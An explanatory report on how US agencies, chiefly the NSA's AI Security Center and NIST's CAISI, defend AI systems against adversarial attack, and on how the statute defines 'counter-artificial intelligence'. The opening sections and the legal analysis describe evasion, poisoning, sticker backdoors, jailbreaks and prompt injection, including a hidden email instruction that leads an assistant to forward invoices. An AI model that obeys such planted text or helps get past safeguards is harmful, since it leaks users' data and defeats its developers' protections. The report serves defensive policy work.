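# Government bodies that defend AI systems against adversarial attack: their mandates and how they are coordinated

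## Attacks on AI systems and the agencies that deal with them

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system err, reveal information or fail, through its inputs, its training data or access to the model. Some of these attacks have no counterpart in ordinary hacking. For example, a person may be able to make a self-driving car misread a road sign by altering the sign's appearance, without touching a computer. Others resemble ordinary break-ins to a company's servers, except that the attacker steals a trained AI model.

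The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, says foreign adversaries already use and test tools against AI systems to gain a military and economic advantage. It has set up a centre to counter them. The centre shares this work with a civilian centre that tests AI models, a civil agency that defends federal networks and, since June 2026, the Treasury. Britain, the European Union and other governments divide the work in their own ways.

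### The kinds of attack

Most of the attacks target machine-learning models. Developers build such a model by running a training algorithm over many examples rather than by writing out rules. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights (billions of them in a large language model), until the model's answers fit the examples. Attackers can interfere during training or once the model is in use.

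The usual names for attacks on AI systems come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards and measurement agency. Its document *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores things (such as whether an email is spam), from generative AI, which produces text or images. Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, because machine-learning researchers and security staff had been using different words for the same things. The guidance is voluntary.

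In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly, so that it still looks normal to a person but the model gets it wrong. For a model f and an input x, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) is the answer the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images made models mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane. In what NIST calls a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate which changes will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the answers. This is harder, but Vassilev and colleagues consider it the most practical kind because it needs only the access that ordinary users have.

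In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. The first known cases, from 2006 and 2008, targeted two security tools: a system that generated signatures of computer worms and a spam filter. A spam filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from the attacker's mail, so an attacker who fills junk messages with everyday words can teach it to reject legitimate mail. Developers of large models gather much of their training text from the internet, where anyone can post.

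A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose someone adds a few hundred pictures of stop signs to a training set, each with a small yellow sticker and each labelled as a speed limit. The model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes an ordinary accuracy test, but it misreads stop signs that have the sticker. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the later input, unless he can tamper with the training code, which is easier when the developer has contracted the training out. A customer who downloads a ready-made model runs a similar risk, because the supplier, or someone who compromised the supplier, may have built in a backdoor.

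Prompt injection is specific to generative AI. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has to read as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish real instructions from text that only looks like them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might tell an airline's chatbot that its earlier rules no longer apply and ask it to print its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text somewhere the model will read it. For example, an outsider might email an employee whose AI assistant has access to the mailbox, and include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the hidden instruction and may follow it. The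 potential harm grows with what the assistant can do, and developers now build models that browse the web and run commands on a computer.

Attackers can also extract training data from a model. If a hospital trains a model on patients' letters, a persistent outsider who asks the right questions may get it to reproduce passages from them. A more limited attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given person's record was in the training set, but that reveals a diagnosis if the set consisted of HIV patients. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent this. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model may still leak data to people who query it, even if its developer kept the data confidential throughout training.

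The last two attacks copy a model or its abilities. In a distillation attack, a rival collects large numbers of answers from another developer's model without permission and trains its own model on them. It might open thousands of accounts under false names and use them to ask millions of questions. The rival never sees the original weights, but its model gains some of the ability that the developer spent heavily to produce. Theft of weights is more direct. An intruder, or an employee with a grudge, copies the file of numbers that makes up the model, and anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring.

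NIST's index of attacks has no entry for model theft or distillation. The nearest is model extraction, an attack on predictive AI in which the attacker sends queries to learn about a model's weights or architecture. The taxonomy deliberately excludes ordinary break-ins, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to existing catalogues of cyberattacks. But theft and copying are among officials' main worries, so a mandate limited to NIST's list would leave out some of what concerns them most. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, for example, gave the NSA's centre the task of helping companies against distillation, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal offices.

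### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists traditionally classify attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information is hidden from people who should not see it. Integrity means that the system does what its owners intend, and availability means that users can use it when they need it. Congress based its definition of "counter-artificial intelligence" on these terms.

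The stop-sign and sticker attacks damage integrity. Extracting training data, distilling a model and stealing its weights damage confidentiality, which Vassilev and colleagues mostly call "privacy", as machine-learning researchers usually do. The poisoned spam filter loses availability once it discards so much good mail that its owner switches it off. Energy-latency attacks also reduce availability, because the attacker sends inputs that take unusually long to process and other users have to wait.

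The same type of attack can cause different kinds of damage. NIST lists indirect prompt injection under all three headings because an attacker can plant text that instructs an assistant to leak a file, give a wrong answer or stop working. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth heading, misuse, which covers attackers who bypass a model's safeguards to use its abilities for harm. The victim is then someone other than the model's owner, who may lose nothing. An agency that receives a report of "prompt injection" therefore knows how the attacker got in but still has to find out what damage was done.

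### Why a patch often does not cure the weakness

A flaw in ordinary software is usually in particular lines of code. The vendor corrects those lines and releases a patch, which removes the flaw for customers who install it. Much of government cybersecurity consists of speeding up this process.

When a model misreads a doctored stop sign, the error comes from all its weights together, so there is no single faulty line of code to fix. The developer can train the model further on doctored signs, which helps against those signs and similar ones, but an attacker can look for an alteration that the training did not cover. The developer can also filter the model's inputs or limit what the system may do based on the model's answer. These measures make an attack harder or less harmful, but they do not remove the weakness.

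Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has information-theoretic security proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on how well common defences can work. Developers adopt most defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

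Data poisoning is hard to undo because deleting the bad samples does not remove what the model has already learned from them. The surest remedy is to retrain the model on clean data, which is expensive for a large model and depends on the developer having found all the bad samples.

AI models run on ordinary servers, so patching the servers' software helps protect them. An agency experienced with deadlines and software updates can probably do a lot to prevent the theft of a model's weights. It can do much less about a stop sign altered to fool a model, because that calls for knowledge of how models learn and how to test them. Few agencies have much of both kinds of expertise, which is one reason the US government has spread the work so widely.

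### The US agencies

Horizon's guide describes the agencies' roles as of June 2026, soon after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

- The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and its director is also National Manager for the security of classified and military networks. Its AI Security Center works with companies, universities and other agencies to defend American AI systems.
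- NIST, in the Commerce Department, develops measurements and voluntary standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out under the centre's new name.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, runs cyber defence for most of the civilian federal government. It also coordinates risk assessment and security guidance for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, energy and finance among them.
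- The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces and has to defend its own information systems. Its Chief Digital and AI Office leads the adoption of AI across the department.
- The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and their supercomputers were the first to host frontier models, the most capable of their day, in classified settings. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the nuclear-weapons laboratories, have secure facilities where the government could test models in secret.
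- The Treasury looks after the security of the financial sector and had no leading part in AI policy until the spring of 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose capabilities alarmed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent enough for him to call in the heads of the largest banks that day. Under Order 14409 it leads the creation of a clearinghouse that will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find weaknesses in software and decide which patches should go out first.
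- In the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of Order 14409, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy has a say in how the government measures models' cyber abilities. Trump has since announced a coordinating task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

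The FBI comes in after the event, as the lead federal agency for investigating computer intrusions.

Some of these descriptions overlap. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" among CAISI's areas of focus, and the NSA says its own centre aims to defend "the Nation's AI". An outsider could not tell from these descriptions which centre to contact. The centres differ in what they may do and for whom. CAISI works with commercial developers openly and by agreement, while the NSA's centre draws on secret intelligence.

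### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

Both centres changed their names in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They do not have to change existing regulations, presidential orders, contracts or grants. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* gives the full text.

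| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| General term in agency documents | Artificial Intelligence (AI) | Super Intelligence (SI) |
| NSA's centre | AI Security Center | Super Intelligence Security Center |
| NIST's centre | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
| Term in existing statutes | artificial intelligence | no change |

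The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, justifies the new name by saying that it "conveys the true capabilities of the technologies being developed today". The Hindustan Times saw the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image at a time of public anger over electricity prices and jobs. The name is awkward because the phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system, so far hypothetical, that far outdoes people at almost every intellectual task, while a federal document from late 2026 may use the term for software as simple as a spam filter.

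The order attaches the new name to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, so the two centres deal with the same systems as before. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advises companies that the order changes no statute, imposes no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump went further on 8 October, posting that the White House regards people who say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", though he named no punishment.

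The government has adopted the new term quickly but somewhat unevenly. By the day after the signing, NIST had retitled a topic page from 2017 *Super intelligence*, but the page still listed NIST's best-known publication on the subject, the AI Risk Management Framework, under its old name. The White House has gone further than its own order requires. Its policy site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, presents a July 2025 presidential order on technology exports as "The American SI Stack". Anyone searching for the documents will need to use both "AI" and "SI", along with their full forms.

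In the order, Trump gave his science and technology adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" and to say whether it should widen or replace the current definition of artificial intelligence. Only Congress can enact the new definition. If it did, laws that rely on the current one could cover more or fewer systems than they do now.

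## What counts as "counter-artificial intelligence" in law

Congress defined "counter-artificial intelligence" in section 6504 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which became law in December 2024 as part of the annual defence act. The NSA's AI Security Center must write guidance on defending against whatever the definition covers. The wording matters less than it would in a criminal statute because the definition applies only to that section, it creates no offence, and the NSA's director may give the centre other tasks. However, companies and agencies have little else to show them which attacks Congress had in mind.

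### The parts of the definition

The definition in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, as reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, covers "techniques or procedures" to "extract information about the behavior or characteristics" of an AI system or to "learn how to manipulate" such a system. In both cases, the purpose must be to "subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system "or adjacent system".

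A fraudster who sends a bank's fraud detector thousands of small payments to see which ones it blocks is extracting information about the system's behaviour. Someone who gets a chatbot to print its confidential instructions is extracting information about its characteristics. Training data fits either category less well. If a hospital's model reproduces a patient's letter, the leak damages confidentiality, but the letter is information about the patient and only loosely a characteristic of the model.

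The phrase "in order to subvert" probably applies to both extraction and learning. The comma before it supports that reading, and so does common sense. Courts sometimes apply a closing phrase only to the item just before it, but here that would make any study of an AI system's behaviour counter-AI, including a developer's own quality checks. The section does not define "subvert". An attempt seems to be enough, because the definition depends on a technique's purpose, not on whether it succeeds.

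Congress did not specify who the attacker must be, so a foreign intelligence service and a teenager can both practise counter-AI. The definition also does not mention permission. Testers hired by a company to break its chatbot use an attacker's methods, and they fall outside the definition only because they want the weaknesses repaired.

The words "or adjacent system" extend the definition to the ordinary software around an AI system. If an AI assistant follows a hidden instruction in an email and forwards invoices to an outsider, the attack breaches the mailbox's confidentiality but leaves the model unchanged. Without these words, a lawyer could argue that the definition did not apply because the compromised system was a mail system. Congress did not specify how close a system must be to count as adjacent. A database that the assistant can search presumably qualifies, but a supplier's computer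 that receives orders from the assistant is a harder case.

### From a Senate bill to the statute

The wording comes from S. 4230, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced on 1 May 2024. The bill defines the term identically, but it also defines two related terms. An "artificial intelligence security vulnerability" is a weakness that a third party could exploit without authorization, for example through data poisoning or evasion attacks. A "security incident" is an event that makes it easier for a third party to extract information about a system or to manipulate it. Because these terms covered the weakness and the event, "counter-artificial intelligence" needed to cover only the attacker's techniques.

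In June, the Senate intelligence committee, which Warner then chaired, copied the definition unchanged into its own bill, as AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) shows. Section 6504, the version that Congress enacted, includes the definition of counter-AI but not the definitions that had accompanied it. Some of the definition's oddities may simply be accidents of moving it between bills.

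Officials have said little about what the definition means. The committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), describes the proposed centre mainly as a place where outside researchers could study AI security, and does not comment on the definition. The closest thing to an official explanation is a press release on S. 4230 from Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), which treats "counter-AI" and "adversarial machine learning" as two names for one body of research, on exploits that people develop "to subvert AI systems". Commentators use the term just as broadly. The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, for instance, warns of adversaries who manipulate how machines interpret data. But courts give little weight to a press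 release about an earlier bill, and no court appears to have ruled on the definition, so applying it to particular cases depends on reading the text.

### Seven cases

| Case | Closest words in the definition | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | "learn how to manipulate" | Working out the alteration is inside; putting it on the sign is arguable |
| Poisoned training data | "learn how to manipulate" | Arguable, unless the attacker experiments first |
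| Prompt injection | Either means, plus "adjacent system" | Mostly inside |
| Jailbreak by a curious user | "learn how to manipulate" | Depends on what "integrity" means |
| Distillation | "extract information about the behavior" | The means fits; the purpose is open to dispute |
| Theft of weights | Information about "characteristics" | Probably inside |
| Probing with no later attack | Either means | Inside if the aim was to subvert |

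Oddly, the definition mentions learning how to manipulate an AI system but not manipulating it. In the road sign example, an attacker who runs a thousand trial images through a copy of the car's model to find a sticker that works is learning how to manipulate the system. He manipulates it only when he puts the sticker on the sign. Someone who copies a sticker design from a published paper may do the same without ever probing a system.

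Poisoning is even harder to fit within the text. A person who slips a few hundred mislabelled pictures into a training set acts on the system directly and need not extract anything from the model or learn anything about it, since the model may not exist yet. If he first trains a small model of his own to see how many pictures he needs, that experiment is learning how to manipulate, but many poisoners could skip it.

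There is a case for reading the definition literally, so that it covers an attacker's preparations but not the attack itself. S. 4230 refers to the ability "to manipulate" an AI system when it defines a security incident, so it could have mentioned manipulation itself here too. But Congress told the centre to help "prevent or mitigate" counter-AI techniques, and there is little to mitigate until someone uses what they have learned. The sponsors also equated the term with adversarial machine learning, a field in which evasion and poisoning are the oldest subjects. The broader reading seems better, mainly because guidance that covered the preparations but ignored the attack would be of little use.

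Prompt injection fits the definition more easily. Attackers usually find a working instruction by trial and error, which counts as learning how to manipulate the system. If the instruction makes a chatbot reveal its hidden rules, they have also extracted information about the system. If it empties a mailbox, the mailbox is an adjacent system.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a student coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock, just to see whether he can. He is learning how to manipulate it. He is also trying to undermine its integrity, even if only out of curiosity, if integrity means that the system does what its owners intend, but not if it means that nobody has tampered with the model or its data. NIST's taxonomy gives the second view some support, because Vassilev and colleagues put bypassing safeguards under a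 separate heading, misuse, which Congress's list lacks.

A rival who distils a model by asking it millions of questions clearly extracts information about its behaviour, but the text does not settle whether the rival's purpose is one the definition covers. The developer would argue that the model's abilities are valuable because competitors cannot see how it produces them, so copying them subverts confidentiality. The rival would reply that the developer sells the answers to anyone with an account, and that the rival wanted a product of his own and left the original working as before.

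A thief who copies the weights has, on one view, complete information about the system's characteristics, and the copying itself breaches confidentiality. But "information about" a system more naturally means findings about it than the system itself. It is also odd to call using a stolen password a technique against AI, because the same method would work just as well on a payroll file.

The definition is broadest when applied to probing. An intelligence service that maps the blind spots of another country's image-recognition system for use in a war has practised counter-AI, even if the war never happens. An academic who sends the same queries to write a paper has not, although the system's logs would look identical. The difficulty of telling the two apart would be a serious problem if the definition carried a penalty, but a centre that writes guidance can advise a company to limit suspicious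 queries without knowing why anyone sent them.

### Whether the 2024 definition already covered theft

In December 2025 Congress gave the centre the further task of developing guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). Congress did not define "technology theft" or change the definition of counter-AI.

An earlier bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), introduced in June, did define technology theft. The term meant any unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation of especially dangerous advanced AI, or of components such as model weights. It included theft by insiders and through "exploitation of public interfaces", which would seem to cover distillation. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (2025) kept this definition in its version of the intelligence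 bill. The enacted text is closer to the Senate companion bill. Sen. Kelly's office said in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* that the companion bill aimed to protect American AI from "theft or sabotage by foreign actors".

The addition may imply that theft was not covered before. Courts generally presume that Congress does not pass redundant language, and the new task would seem redundant if guidance against counter-AI already had to deal with theft. The amendment's wording also supports this reading. Congress told the NSA to identify parts of the AI supply chain that would help adversaries make progress on advanced AI, "or" would let them compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems. The "or" suggests that a rival's gain from copying and the compromise of a system are separate harms, and the 2024 definition covers only compromise.

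The reply is that the new task adds to the law even if theft was already covered, because it focuses on foreign states and advanced AI and requires the NSA to study the supply chain and publish what it produces. Confidentiality is the first property listed in the 2024 definition, and copying a secret file clearly breaches it. Courts are also wary of using a later Congress's additions to interpret what an earlier one meant.

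The NSA had regarded protecting AI from theft as part of the centre's job from the start. Breaking Defense reported that Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, spoke of "digital attacks, theft and damage" when he announced the centre in September 2023, more than a year before section 6504. According to SecurityWeek, the centre grew out of an NSA study that had named protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major challenge. Congress may simply have written an existing practice into law.

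The negotiators did not explain why they added the theft clause, and the two committees' joint *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* does not mention section 6601. The Senate committee's own bill apparently had no such clause, since its report, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), mentions only a research test-bed among the centre's new tasks. The addition is decent evidence that members wanted an express order on theft, though it does little to show that the earlier definition excluded theft.

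Whether the 2024 definition covers theft now matters mainly when the thief is not a foreign state. The House bill's "threat actors" included "other highly resourced actors", while the enacted clause mentions only nation-state adversaries. A criminal gang that steals weights to sell them, or a private company that distils a rival's model for itself, therefore falls under the statute's express tasks only if the definition covers what it did. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the centre work on distillation, which may settle what its staff do but not what the statute means. Congress may not clarify the point soon. *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Senate committee's August 2026 report on the next intelligence bill, describes new tasks for the centre but no change to the definition.

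### Cybersecurity, attacks with AI, and AI safety

The NSA's own term is broader than counter-AI. Nakasone spoke of "AI security" in 2023, and the agency's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page now uses "SI Security", which it defines as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model learns the wrong thing when it trains on poisoned data, does the wrong thing when it misreads a doctored sign, and reveals the wrong thing when it recites a patient's letter. The agency adds that the work protects training data, models, abilities and lifecycles from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". This wording covers poisoning and theft without the strained interpretations above. It has no legal force, but it probably reflects how the centre's staff see their job better than the statute does.

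The NSA treats AI security as an extension of ordinary cybersecurity, and Nakasone called it "principally a cybersecurity responsibility". It also covers things most software lacks, such as training data and the abilities a model acquires from it. In their one-page summary of S. 4230, *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Warner and Tillis drew on NIST's risk framework to argue for treating these separately, on the grounds that AI systems are more opaque than other software and their failures are harder to predict.

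A ransomware attack on a hospital's servers is a matter of ordinary cybersecurity, even if one of the servers runs a diagnostic model. The attack makes the model unavailable, but the criminals have not learned anything about the model or manipulated anything in it. If they instead manipulate the hospital's chatbot into opening the billing database, they are using a counter-AI method against a conventional target, and the database is an adjacent system.

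An attack carried out with AI uses it as a weapon, and the victims may own no AI at all, as when a swindler has a model write ten thousand convincing emails. Officials often mention such attacks together with attacks on AI. Warner spoke of threats "posed by – and to" the technology, and the Senate committee's 2024 report refers to threats "emanating from, or directed at" AI systems. The two can also occur in sequence, with different victims, as when someone jailbreaks a model (an attack on AI) and then has it write malicious software (an attack with AI). The word "adversarial" is ambiguous too. The Senate committee's 2026 report uses it for AI systems that interact with those of American intelligence agencies. There it appears to describe whose side the AI is on, whereas in "adversarial machine learning" it describes what somebody is doing to the AI.

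AI safety concerns the harm that a system may do when it operates, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill defined a safety incident as an event that raises the risk of physical or psychological harm, or of danger to life, health, property or the environment. Its definition of a security incident requires a third party. If a self-driving car misses a stop sign in heavy snow, that is only a safety incident. If it misses the sign because someone put a sticker on it, the event fits both definitions, and investigators may not know for weeks whether it was an attack. A model that departs from its instructions when nobody has manipulated it may be dangerous, but the departure alone is not counter-AI.

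## The NSA's AI Security Center and what the law asks of it

Nakasone announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, in his last months as NSA director, and Congress gave it a statutory basis fifteen months later. Congress added to its functions in December 2025, and President Trump gave it further work in June 2026. The centre now has much more to do than Nakasone described, but it still has no power to compel companies to act.

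### Nakasone's announcement

The new centre was to bring together several existing NSA groups working on AI security, according to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023). Nakasone wanted it to become the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Its users would be the defense industrial base (the companies that supply the US military) and the "national security enterprise" (the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with classified or military systems). He expected its staff to work with industry, national laboratories, universities and some foreign partners.

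Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reports Nakasone's reasons for putting the centre at the NSA: the agency was already responsible for securing national security systems and had close ties to defence contractors. He also wanted the centre to draw on foreign intelligence. An agency that intercepts a foreign service's messages may learn of a plan to steal a model before the developer sees anything odd in its logs, and a civilian standards body has no comparable source.

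AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023) reported that Nakasone placed the centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA staff work with private industry and international partners to protect defence contractors, mainly against China and Russia. He did not say who would lead the centre or how large it would be. Because it rested on his decision alone, a later director could presumably have closed it just as easily.

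Congress described the centre's role in much weaker verbs than Clark's article, which the Defense Department published. The article opens by saying that the centre would "oversee the development and integration" of AI in national security systems.

### The functions in the 2024 statute

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, the U.S. Congress required the NSA's director to establish the centre within 90 days of enactment, by 23 March 2025. The NSA had already announced the centre in 2023, so the deadline mattered little. The more important change was that the law now required the centre to exist.

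The centre's first duty under the statute is to develop guidance "to prevent or mitigate" counter-AI techniques. Congress named no audience, so the centre may write for hospitals and banks as well as missile makers. Congress also set no deadline and did not say whether the guidance must be public, so the centre could meet this duty with a single classified paper or many public web pages.

The centre must also promote "secure artificial intelligence adoption practices", but only among managers of national security systems and elements of the defense industrial base. This group includes a supplier of aircraft parts that uses an AI model to inspect welds, but not the hospital or the bank. An AI developer counts only if it supplies the military. The centre can promote these practices by advising, training and persuading, but a manager who ignores its advice has not broken this section. The NSA's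 firmer authority over national security systems comes from the director's separate role as National Manager.

Finally, the centre has "such other functions as the Director considers appropriate", so the director can give it a new job without going back to Congress. Horizon describes two jobs the centre had taken on by the summer of 2026. Its staff work with CAISI, the civilian testing centre, on evaluations of AI models, and they advise a joint effort by the NSA and Cyber Command on how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. The advisory work arguably falls under promoting secure adoption, but the work on evaluations probably needs the open-ended clause.

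That clause lets the director expand the centre's work, but it gives the NSA no new powers. If the director told the centre to inspect the data centres of every large AI developer, the inspections would be a proper function of the centre, but its staff would need each company's permission to enter, because section 6504 gives them no right of entry. The director could also assign the centre so much other work that it had little time for guidance, because Congress set no minimum amount of guidance work.

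### When the NSA may close the centre

Congress enacted section 6504 on 23 December 2024. The director may close the centre "not earlier than 3 years" after that date, so he cannot close it before 23 December 2027. He must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report at least six months before closing it. The report must give the reasons, including the centre's effectiveness, its priority and what the NSA would gain by using the resources elsewhere.

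The director would have to deliver the report by 23 June 2027 to close the centre on the first permitted day. Delivering it earlier would not allow an earlier closing, because the three-year minimum would still apply. If he delivered it on 1 October 2027, the earliest closing date would be 1 April 2028.

The centre continues unless a director chooses to close it. The committees cannot veto a closure, but six months gives them some time to change the law or press the agency through its budget. The rule restricts closing the centre but not shrinking it, so a director who wanted to be rid of it could reassign most of the staff without sending anyone a report. Section 6504 requires no other report, so the committees would have to ask how the centre was doing.

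The December 2025 amendment moved the closure rule from subsection (d) to subsection (e) without changing its wording, so the three years still run from December 2024. The center is therefore guaranteed to exist for only about two years after Congress added the work on theft.

### What Congress dropped from the Senate draft

The Senate intelligence committee had proposed a center closer to a laboratory. Its June 2024 draft, which AGORA reproduces as section 505, listed a research test bed for companies and universities first among the center's functions.

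A university researcher who wants to find out whether a certain kind of poisoning works on a large commercial model usually has to experiment on a smaller one and guess whether the result carries over, because the developer keeps the weights secret. Under the draft, she could have worked on the commercial model itself in a secure environment at a subsidised price, if the developer agreed. The NSA could have restricted what she published only as far as necessary to protect classified information or the developer's secrets. Other federal agencies could have used the test bed if they paid its costs.

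The draft also required the director to find ways to give independent researchers access to models that vendors had volunteered for testing, possibly through incentives in government contracts. It required the centre to coordinate with the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which became CAISI in 2025.

Congress left all of this out of the enacted text. It kept the guidance, the promotion of secure practices and the open-ended clause, and added the closure rule. Without that rule, a director would probably have needed a new law to close the centre.

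A director can still build a test bed or coordinate with NIST under the open-ended clause, but does not have to, and a subsidy for outside researchers is easy to cut when no law requires it. Even if the test bed requirement had become law, the project would have had an early setback. The draft required the NSA to use, as far as practicable, computing infrastructure provided under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, less than a month after section 6504 became law.

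### From a "playbook" to guidance on theft

Rep. Darin LaHood's H.R. 3919, the U.S. House bill that defined technology theft, would have required the NSA's director, acting through the AI Security Center, to write an "AI Security Playbook" on how to keep the most dangerous AI technology from being stolen. Congress addressed the subject in the amendment of 18 December 2025, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), but asked for considerably less.

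| | H.R. 3919 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | An "AI Security Playbook" | "Security guidance" |
| Work with outsiders | The director must consult leading developers and researchers, and work with a federally funded research centre | The director may work with agencies, researchers and companies, on a voluntary basis |
| Government involvement in building advanced AI | The playbook must analyse it | No mention |
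| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | None |
| Publication | A public version, with a classified annex if needed | Classified or unclassified, as the director thinks appropriate |

The playbook would also have covered the government's own role. The NSA would have had to identify any security levels so high that the government would need to be substantially involved in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It would then have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, with vetted staff, controlled access, protected model weights and counter-espionage measures. The bill stated that the request to identify those security levels did not authorise any regulation.

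Even so, a developer might well have read the study as a first step toward a government takeover of its most advanced work. A supporter could answer that a plan does not commit anyone to carrying it out, and that officials who need one during a crisis will not have 270 days to write it. Section 6601 leaves the subject out and so avoids the argument.

The law also requires the director to do three things when he develops the guidance. He must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, focusing on theft or sabotage by foreign states, and the parts of the supply chain and of a product's life that such states could exploit. He must also set out strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from their cyberattacks. Those five verbs match the five functions in the original version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use, so security managers at AI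 companies would probably find the structure familiar.

Section 6601 sets no deadline, which may matter more than the thinner contents. If the bill's timetable had run from the date Congress enacted section 6601, the NSA would have owed its first report on 18 March 2026 and its final one on 14 September 2026.

H.R. 3919 and Section 6601 differ less on cooperation with companies than they first appear to. H.R. 3919 would have required the director to review developers' security policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit facilities where people develop AI, but it gave him no power to make developers cooperate. Section 6601 does not impose those duties.

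The voluntary clause in section 6601 also lets the director provide computing resources to his collaborators, a small remnant of the abandoned test bed. He could lend machines to a university group that studies how thieves might extract a model's weights, but the group could not demand them. Although the clause covers collaboration on AI "safety and security", which is a wider subject than theft, it applies only to work on the theft guidance, so it is not a general licence to study dangerous models.

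The director "shall publish" this guidance and may update it, whereas the 2024 text includes no duty to publish guidance on counter-AI. But he may classify the guidance and choose who receives it, so he could apparently comply by giving a classified document to a few developers whose employees have security clearances. Restricting access makes sense for a detailed list of weak points, which would be just as useful to a thief, but a small AI company with no cleared employees would get no help from it.

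### The tasks in Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026 (date confirmed by CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*), rescinding the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. Much of the new memorandum is about getting soldiers and intelligence officers to use AI sooner, but it is also meant to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation, as Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported.

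The memorandum gives the NSA's director a part in five main tasks. The deadlines below follow from its limits of 90 and 120 days.

| Task | Others responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI | Defense and energy secretaries; director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| Roadmap for computing resources, including an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the budget director lead; the NSA's director is one of those they must coordinate with | 3 September 2026 |
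| Exchanges through which agencies share data and models | Defense and energy secretaries; director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
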